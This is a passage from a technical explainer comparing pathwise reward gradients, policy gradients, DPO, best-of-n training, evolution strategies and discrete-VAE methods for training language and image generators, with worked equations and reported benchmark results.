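| EntRGi | 3.91 | 2.44 | 5.70 |

Of the two simpler gradient methods, the average embedding beat straight-through on all three prompt sets at a temperature of 0.7 but lost on all three at 0.1. EntRGi had the highest reward at both temperatures, except on Reward-Bench-2 at 0.7.

These scores come from the same reward model that guided the responses. The differences were much smaller when a separate judge model scored the responses. Its scores were around 4, and EntRGi's were 0.02 to 0.10 higher than those of the best of four samples. The judge's scores also showed over-optimisation, because they collapsed with more than about four gradient steps at each stage of generation.

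Tejaswi and colleagues also loosened the requirement for a shared vocabulary. They assigned a zero embedding to tokens missing from the reward model's vocabulary, so these tokens received no gradient. EntRGi still improved the best response when only about half of the vocabulary matched.

They then trained the model on responses guided by the reward gradient, using ordinary backpropagation to raise the log-probability of those responses. The reward gradient changes which responses the model trains on, but it never passes through the sampled tokens to the model's weights. For the same number of training steps, this method reached a reward up to 0.90 higher than diffu-GRPO, a policy-gradient method for diffusion language models. The paper reports this as a relative improvement of 70%, but that percentage depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Each step also takes longer because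 the program has to differentiate through the reward model, and the new method converged in less time than diffu-GRPO in only one of four settings.

### Refining a response before choosing each token

Ordinary left-to-right models can also use reward gradients without any training. *∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts with a complete draft answer and treats the logits at all its positions as adjustable numbers. Gradient steps change these logits to increase a constant times the reward plus the draft's log-probability under the language model. The log-probability term discourages drafts that score well but no longer read like normal text. The forward pass uses the token with the largest logit at each position, and the backward pass uses the straight-through estimator.

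The program then draws a new first token from the adjusted logits. If it differs from the old one, the model writes a new continuation, and the program keeps the new token only if the complete new answer gets a higher reward. The program repeats this for the next token, skipping positions where the model is already confident. A biased gradient does less harm here than in training, because the program uses it only to propose a change, then accepts or rejects that change based on the reward of real text.

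Wang and colleagues tested whether the gradient improves the proposals by counting how often the program rejected them. If the program drew eight independent samples in turn and accepted each one only if it beat the best so far, it would reject 66% of them on average. With gradient steps, it rejected between 29% and 40%, depending on the model.

The gains in accuracy were smaller. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen-2.5-7B solved, with up to eight drafts for each of the first three methods. Self-consistency picks the most common answer, while best of eight picks the one with the highest reward.

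| Method | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 69.8 | 49.4 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| Best of eight | 70.2 | 50.1 | 22.5 | 13.3 |
| ∇-Reasoner | 71.0 | 51.5 | 23.3 | 15.0 |
| Training with GRPO | 70.8 | 52.8 | 20.8 | 16.7 |

The paper's claimed improvement of over 20% is relative to greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and solved 43.8% of MATH-500. The improvement over best of eight on MATH-500 is 0.8 points, but it was 2.6 and 3.6 points for two instruction-tuned models. The AIME sets have only 30 problems per year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

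Wang and colleagues also report up to 40.2% fewer model calls than the sampling methods. They count generating one token as one call and processing a whole draft in parallel as one call, and they acknowledge that this count reflects actual running time only under ideal hardware conditions. The reward model must again share the language model's vocabulary.

### Reasoning in soft tokens

The methods so far use soft tokens to produce better ordinary text. Soft thinking also uses them in the finished system, where the model reasons in mixtures of tokens and switches to real tokens only for its answer. The hope is that a mixture can carry more information than a single token, or even represent several lines of reasoning at once.

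Plain soft thinking involves no random draw, so the model keeps reinforcing its most probable line of reasoning, which hurts its performance. In tests by Wu and colleagues, plain soft thinking averaged 72.1% over eight benchmarks with one 32-billion-parameter model, while ordinary sampling averaged 78.5%. Adding Gumbel noise before forming each soft token raised the score to 79.6%. Two other models also did slightly better with noisy soft tokens than with ordinary sampling.

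Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, trained models to reason in this way. Their method generates a group of reasoning paths with Gumbel-softmax and scores each final answer. The noisy values are the same reparameterised sums as in Gumbel-max, with log-probabilities in place of logits and εᵢ as the Gumbel noise:

gᵢ = log pᵢ + εᵢ

But the training step treats the noisy values g as the model's action instead of differentiating the reward along this path. It multiplies the gradient of the log-density of g by the advantage, just as a policy gradient does for a token.

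Training needs a policy gradient because the reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, has no useful slope, and the model still samples the answer as ordinary tokens. A pathwise gradient would be zero however smooth the reasoning before the answer was. A policy gradient needs a probability for each action, but the softmax assigns probabilities only to single tokens, not to vectors of mixture weights. Training therefore uses the density of the Gumbel noise instead.

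For one token, the log-density of the noisy value is −(gᵢ − log pᵢ) − exp(−(gᵢ − log pᵢ)). With gᵢ held fixed, its derivative with respect to log pᵢ is

1 − exp(−εᵢ)

For the earlier noise values of −0.19, 1.50 and 0.37, the three derivatives are −0.21, 0.78 and 0.31. If the answer is correct, the update favours the second and third tokens, whose noise was high, and disfavours the first. Ordinary GRPO would directly reinforce only the one token it had drawn. Because exp(−εᵢ) averages 1, the derivatives average zero, as the proof for baselines requires.

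Zheng and colleagues compared the method with ordinary GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy for a single attempt and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model | GRPO, one attempt | SofT-GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, 32 attempts | SofT-GRPO, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.28 | 61.39 | 82.39 | 85.18 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 32.60 | 32.83 | 55.32 | 57.06 |
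| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.69 | 73.74 | 88.12 | 90.18 |

The average gain over GRPO is 2.19 points for 32 attempts, but only 0.13 points for a single attempt, which is too small to show an advantage. Zheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcing several tokens at each step preserves more varied reasoning. Part of the gain arises because GRPO left two of the three models solving fewer problems in 32 attempts than they did before training.

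The soft tokens in these experiments were also close to discrete. The Gumbel-softmax temperature was 0.1, which put 99.9% of the weight on one token in the earlier example. Training collapsed when Zheng and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.25, even though this still puts 94% of the weight on one token in the same example. They attribute the collapse to mixtures outside the range of embeddings that the model had learned to process.

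## Is discreteness the reason for reinforcement learning?

Discreteness is only part of the reason why RLHF uses reinforcement learning. A sampled token has no useful derivative, so developers can't simply backpropagate a reward model's score into a language model. But developers also use policy gradients to train some image generators, which sample continuous quantities, and there are several ways to train language models without policy gradients.

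### Image generators have a differentiable path

An image diffusion model removes noise in a few dozen steps. In a common sampler, each step draws from a Gaussian whose mean comes from a neural network:

xₜ₋₁ = μ(xₜ) + σₜε

This is the variational autoencoder's formula, applied many times in a row. Once the program has drawn the noise, the final image is a differentiable function of the network's weights. If a smooth network also computes the reward, backpropagation can run from the reward to the weights.

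The same step also suits a policy gradient. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step as an action. Because the step is Gaussian, its log-density has an exact formula, whose derivative with respect to the mean is ε/σₜ. The paper's method, DDPO, multiplies the gradients of these log-densities by the reward of the finished image, so it doesn't need to differentiate the reward.

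Image generators therefore allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of gradient. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, backpropagated rewards through the sampling of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model. One reward was a network that predicts how people would rate an image's beauty from 1 to 10. Their method, DRaFT, raised this score more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

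*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion with a method called AlignProp. On the same four processors, AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach a score of 2.8 on a model of human preferences, while DDPO took about 23 hours. The table gives the average rewards on prompts unseen in training, after 100 passes through the training prompts.

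| Method | Beauty, new animals | Human preference, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, untrained | 5.64 | 2.86 |
| Reward-weighted training | 6.04 | 2.91 |
| DDPO | 6.82 | 2.93 |
| AlignProp | 8.71 | 3.32 |

These scores come from the same reward models used in training, but people also preferred AlignProp's images to DDPO's. They chose AlignProp's image for quality in 82.4% of comparisons and for how well it matched the prompt in 63.6%.

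The faster method uses much more memory. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that storing every intermediate value for 50 denoising steps would take about 1 terabyte. Training only small added matrices halved this, and recomputing most of the intermediate values during the backward pass reduced it to 15 gigabytes.

Training with reward gradients can also exploit a reward model's flaws quickly. Clark and colleagues found that images improved at first, but that the model eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring image every time. They tried a KL penalty and early stopping, but scaling down the changes that training had made to the weights worked best. The problem also occurs with policy gradients. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on a human-preference reward with a policy gradient and no KL penalty, and its images lost their variety. A faster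 method reaches the flaw after fewer updates, so a fair comparison of over-optimisation would look at models with equal rewards.

### Policy gradients for images

Image developers still use policy gradients despite these results. *LeapAlign* (2026), which proposes a reward-gradient method, notes that methods based on GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that came from language models, are popular for image generators. It also points out that image generators, unlike language models, have a continuous and differentiable sampling process, and that reward gradients often converge faster and more stably.

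Flow-GRPO trains image generators with a policy gradient, which does not differentiate through the sampler, even though the sampler is differentiable. The generators are flow-matching models, which are close relatives of diffusion models. The network predicts a velocity, and the sampler follows this velocity from the initial noise to an image. Usually only the initial noise is random, but a policy gradient needs random actions with known probabilities. Flow-GRPO therefore adds Gaussian noise to every step and adjusts the velocity to keep the same distribution of images at each noise level.

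The rewards explain why this was worthwhile. One reward compared the number of objects in the image with the number in the prompt:

reward = 1 − |number generated − number requested| / number requested

If the prompt asks for four cups and the image contains three, the reward is 0.75. A tiny change to the pixels almost never changes the count, so the derivative of the reward is zero. Another reward counts the letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the text in the image into the requested text, so it also changes only in jumps.

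With such rewards, Flow-GRPO raised the accuracy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions. Its accuracy in writing requested text rose from 59% to 92%. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained another generator, FLUX.1-dev, with the gradient of a human-preference model, and its GenEval score rose from 63% to 70%. These results show how much a developer can gain from being able to optimise the measurement they care about. They do not show that Flow-GRPO's gradient estimate was better, because the two experiments used different generators and Flow-GRPO trained directly on the kind of task that GenEval tests.

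Other image work also builds on Flow-GRPO. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) uses the published Flow-GRPO code and changes only the reward, which it replaces with a weighted sum of rule-based scores. *CANDOR* (2026) also trains with Flow-GRPO, and *OP-GRPO* (2026) adapts the method to reuse older samples.

The added randomness creates a mismatch between training and use, because developers usually turn it off when they use the finished model. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* studies the resulting difference in reward between the stochastic and deterministic samplers. In its experiments, the difference narrowed during training, and training with more noise improved the images from the deterministic sampler.

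A policy gradient is noisy for images too, because the reward is a single number that multiplies random changes in a very large number of pixels. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) found that Flow-GRPO began to introduce visible artefacts after long training. The paper attributes this to updates that consist mostly of noise unrelated to the reward.

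Their alternative generates two similar images from the same initial noise. If the second image differs from the first by Δx and earns ΔR more reward, the method pushes the model in the direction ΔR·Δx. When the second image is worse, ΔR is negative, so the push is towards the first. In their experiments, this method reached higher rewards than Flow-GRPO, and faster. It needs only the rewards of the two images, so it also works for object counts and human ratings.

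### Rewards without a slope

A pathwise gradient requires a differentiable sample and a reward with a useful gradient with respect to that sample. Tokens are discrete, so sampling them isn't differentiable. Many rewards also lack a useful gradient, and this would still be a problem if the model's samples were continuous.

| | Reward has a useful slope | Reward has no useful slope |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous sample | Image scored by a preference network | Image scored by counting objects |
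| Tokens | Text scored by a reward model | Code scored by unit tests |

Only the top-left case allows an ordinary pathwise gradient. In the bottom-right case, even a perfect reparameterisation for tokens would not be enough. If a program passed seven of its ten unit tests, a small change in its representation would still leave the result at seven, so the derivative would be zero. The derivative would also be zero for a checker that compares a final answer with the correct one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards relies on rewards of this kind.

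Live human ratings present a different difficulty because the training program receives only a number and has no formula to differentiate, even though a person's opinion of an image may well change smoothly with its pixels. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values. Measuring the slope with respect to each one would take at least that many further ratings, and most of the changes would be too small for the person to see. McAllister and colleagues name human ratings as the most notable case of a reward without a derivative.

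One can sometimes replace such a reward with a smooth one. Black and colleagues trained a model to produce images that compress to small files, using the file size as the reward. Clark and colleagues pursued the same aim with a differentiable version of JPEG compression. They trained the model to minimise the distance between an image and its compressed copy. This distance is small for simple images. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a more general approach, which is to train a network to imitate the original reward and then differentiate the network.

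The reward model in RLHF is already a network of this kind, since it stands in for human judgment, so RLHF with a reward model belongs in the bottom-left case, where discreteness is the obstacle. But such a network only approximates what it replaces, and a strong optimiser will find places where the two differ. A unit test does not need replacing if the training method can use its result directly.

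### Long chains of derivatives

Even when the sample and the reward are both differentiable, the pathwise gradient can work poorly for training. As with soft tokens, the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps, and the product can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The earlier example cos(kz) shows how the pathwise estimate can fail. Suppose z is drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, each step of a chain doubles the number it receives, and the reward is the cosine of the final result. After ten steps, the reward is cos(1,024z). The true gradient is almost zero, as with cos(5z), but the pathwise estimate has a variance of about 524,000, compared with about 0.5 for the score-function estimate. Each derivative is correct for an extremely small change in z but gives no useful information about the average reward.

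*Gradients Are Not All You Need* (Metz and colleagues, 2021) describes this failure in recurrent neural networks, physical simulations and learned optimisers, and traces it to the matrices of derivatives that the chain rule multiplies. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh and colleagues, 2022) adds that stiff or discontinuous physical systems can make the pathwise gradient noisy or biased, and proposes a weighted combination of the pathwise and score-function estimates.

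Image generators have a milder form of the problem. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient grew as they backpropagated through more of the 50 denoising steps, and limiting its size helped only partly. For the beauty reward, results got worse when they backpropagated through more than ten steps, and differentiating only the last step gave the best reward for the compute. This shorter gradient ignores how the weights influence the image through the first 49 steps, but training with it still changes the whole sampling process because every step uses the same weights.

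Prabhudesai and colleagues also had trouble with the full chain, which made their model produce the same image for every prompt within two passes through the data. But differentiating only the last step was too little. With the human-preference reward, the model scored 2.91 with one step, 3.14 with ten, and 3.30 with a random number of steps between 0 and 50 for each update. The two groups used different training lengths and different rules for cutting the chain, so their results do not show how long it should be.

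More recent methods shorten the chain. FlowBP, by Wang, Niu and colleagues, first generates an image without storing anything for the backward pass. It then recomputes a few of the steps and treats the inputs to most of them as constants. The contributions of these steps add up instead of multiplying, and at most one derivative from one step to another remains. On three image generators, the three versions of FlowBP beat earlier reward-gradient methods on most measures. The experiments did not include a policy-gradient method.

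These results matter for language models because a response can contain thousands of tokens, and GRADE's gradients exploded with only 64 when it used soft tokens throughout. A policy gradient sums one log-probability gradient per token and never multiplies derivatives from one sampled token to the next, so it avoids this kind of exponential growth. Its variance can still grow with length, as the earlier examples showed. Even if tokens had a smooth path, a policy gradient might therefore still be preferable for long responses.

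### Direct preference optimisation

Discreteness does not force developers to use a policy gradient either. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of existing responses instead.

It starts from the optimal probabilities under the KL penalty, given earlier:

π*(x) = π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes them sum to 1. Computing Z would require a sum over every possible response. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

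r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π_ref(x)) + β log Z

The standard model of human preferences, which reward models also use, says that a labeller prefers response x to response y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ is the sigmoid function. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they have the same Z, and it cancels in the subtraction. What remains contains only the probabilities that the two models give to the two responses. DPO replaces π* by the model in training, π, and minimises

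loss = −log σ(β log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)))

where x is the preferred response. The pairs come from a fixed dataset, so plain backpropagation gives the right gradient, as in pretraining.

In the earlier two-token example, the reference model gave A and B equal probability, A earned a reward of 1, B earned 0, and β was 0.1. A labeller would prefer A with probability σ(1), or 73%. If A has logit θ and B has logit 0, DPO's loss on such labels is lowest when βθ = 1, which means θ = 10. The model then picks B about once in 22,000 draws, as in the RLHF solution. This agreement depends on having enough labels. If A won every comparison in a small dataset, the loss would keep falling as θ grew, so no finite θ would minimise it.

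DPO avoids generating responses and training a separate reward model, but it needs labelled pairs of responses and learns only about the responses in those pairs. During training, the model may begin to favour responses that no labeller has compared. A method that samples from the current model would generate these responses and score them.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO in summarisation and simple dialogue. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that a well-tuned PPO did better on every task tested, including competitive programming. For image generators, Liu and colleagues reported that Flow-GRPO clearly beat versions of DPO, including one that collected new samples during training. Developers of a method usually tune it more carefully than its rivals, which may explain part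 of these differences.

### Training on the best samples

Another alternative is to sample several responses to each prompt, keep the one with the highest reward, and train on it with the pretraining loss, as if a person had written it. The reward only selects the text, so it can be a unit test or a human choice.

If a model picks the better of two tokens with probability p, the best of n samples is the better token with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.5 and n = 4 this is 94%, so imitating the selected samples would be a large improvement. If the model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, the chance that any of four samples is correct is 0.4%, so the program must usually skip the prompt or train on a mistake.

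Each round also costs n generated responses for every one that it uses. If no two responses earn the same reward, the distribution of the best response has a KL divergence of

log n − (n − 1)/n

from the original distribution. This is 0.64 for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16. Reaching a divergence of 10 in a single round would take about 60,000 samples per prompt. Developers therefore repeat the process with smaller groups, sampling from the updated model in each round.

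Another version keeps all the samples but gives more weight to those with higher rewards. Black and colleagues used weights proportional to exp(βr), where β here controls how strongly the weights depend on the reward. They also tried keeping only the samples with rewards above a threshold. They report that DDPO clearly beat reward-weighted training, even when reward-weighted training ran for several rounds.

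That result may not carry over to language models, because their log-probabilities can be computed exactly. Black and colleagues explain that a diffusion model's training loss only approximates the log-probability of an image, so reward-weighted training of diffusion models has a weak theoretical basis.

Training on selected answers can differ very little from using a policy gradient. Suppose a correct answer has reward 1, a wrong one has reward 0, and the program trains only on correct answers. For one update on fresh samples, the average gradient is E[R ∇log p(x)], which is REINFORCE without a baseline. The methods differ when the program takes many steps on the same selected answers, or keeps the best answer in a group regardless of its reward.

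### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies move the randomness from the tokens to the weights. The program adds Gaussian noise to all the weights, generates responses with the changed model and records their average reward. After repeating this with different noise, it moves the weights towards the changes that did well. If J(θ) is the average reward, s is the size of the noise and ε is a vector of standard Gaussian draws, the estimate is

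J(θ + sε) ε / s

This is the score-function identity again, with the weights as the random quantity. It gives the gradient of the reward averaged over nearby models, which is close to the ordinary gradient when s is small. In the two-token example at θ = 0, raising and lowering θ by 0.1 gives average rewards of 0.525 and 0.475, respectively. Their difference divided by 0.2 is 0.25, the true gradient.

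The method does not need backpropagation, so it avoids storing intermediate values. It also does not need the probability of any token. Its drawback is that the error in the estimated gradient grows with the number of weights. If the reward changes linearly with D weights and the program averages estimates from N changed models, the error is typically about √(D/N) times as long as the gradient. With a billion weights and 30 changed models, it is almost 6,000 times as long.

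*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu and colleagues, 2025) reports fine-tuning all the weights of models with billions of parameters, using about 30 randomly changed copies of the model per update. It also reports better sample efficiency than PPO and GRPO. These results are surprising because that calculation had long made the method look hopeless for language models. The method may work because the reward depends strongly on only a few combinations of weights, so most of the noise barely affects it. A random change that is harmless for one task could still damage the model's other abilities, so a high reward on the training task does not show that the method can replace reinforcement learning in general.

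### Autoencoders with discrete codes

Whether the reparameterisation trick works depends on whether the sampled variable is continuous or discrete, not on the type of model. Variational autoencoders can use the trick when their codes are continuous. When the codes are discrete, gradients cannot pass through the samples to the encoder, which is the same problem a language model has, and reinforcement learning is one way around it.

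In *Discrete Variational Autoencoding via Policy Search* (2025), Drolet, Al-Hafez and colleagues trained a discrete variational autoencoder with a method called DAPS. The encoder is a transformer, like most language models, and it draws the code one symbol at a time, with each symbol depending on the earlier ones, as in a sentence. The reward for a code is the reconstruction term of the ELBO, which is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image.

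DAPS does not differentiate the reward. For each image it draws several codes z from the encoder q and gives each one a weight proportional to

exp((A(z) − β log q(z)) / (η + β))

A is the reward relative to the other codes for the same image. β controls how widely the encoder spreads its probability over codes, and η limits the size of each update. The program then raises the log-probability of each code in proportion to its weight. Suppose two codes have rewards of 1 and 0 and β is close to zero. With η = 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. With η = 10, they are 0.52 and 0.48, so the better code gets only slightly more weight. The formula comes from the same kind of penalised optimum as DPO, and the update resembles reward-weighted training.

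The table compares DAPS with two soft approximations and with PPO. It gives the reconstruction log-probability minus a small penalty, so higher is better.

| Method | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| DAPS | −49.5 | 1,186 |
| Gumbel-softmax | −52.8 | 705 |
| Gumbel-Rao | −55.6 | 217 |
| PPO | −101.0 | 416 |

PPO came last on the digits and third on the photographs, so avoiding the biased gradient does not fully explain why reinforcement learning won. The choice of algorithm made a large difference.

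Drolet and colleagues also trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using codes of 1,024 symbols, each with 1,024 possible values. These codes are much closer in size to a language model's responses than those in the earlier autoencoder tests. DAPS had an FID error of 48.65, where FID measures how far the reconstructed images differ statistically from real ones. The next best method, which rounds the encoder's output and uses a straight-through gradient, had 60.48, and Gumbel-Rao had 73.21. They left Gumbel-softmax out of this comparison because it was too unstable at the standard learning rate.
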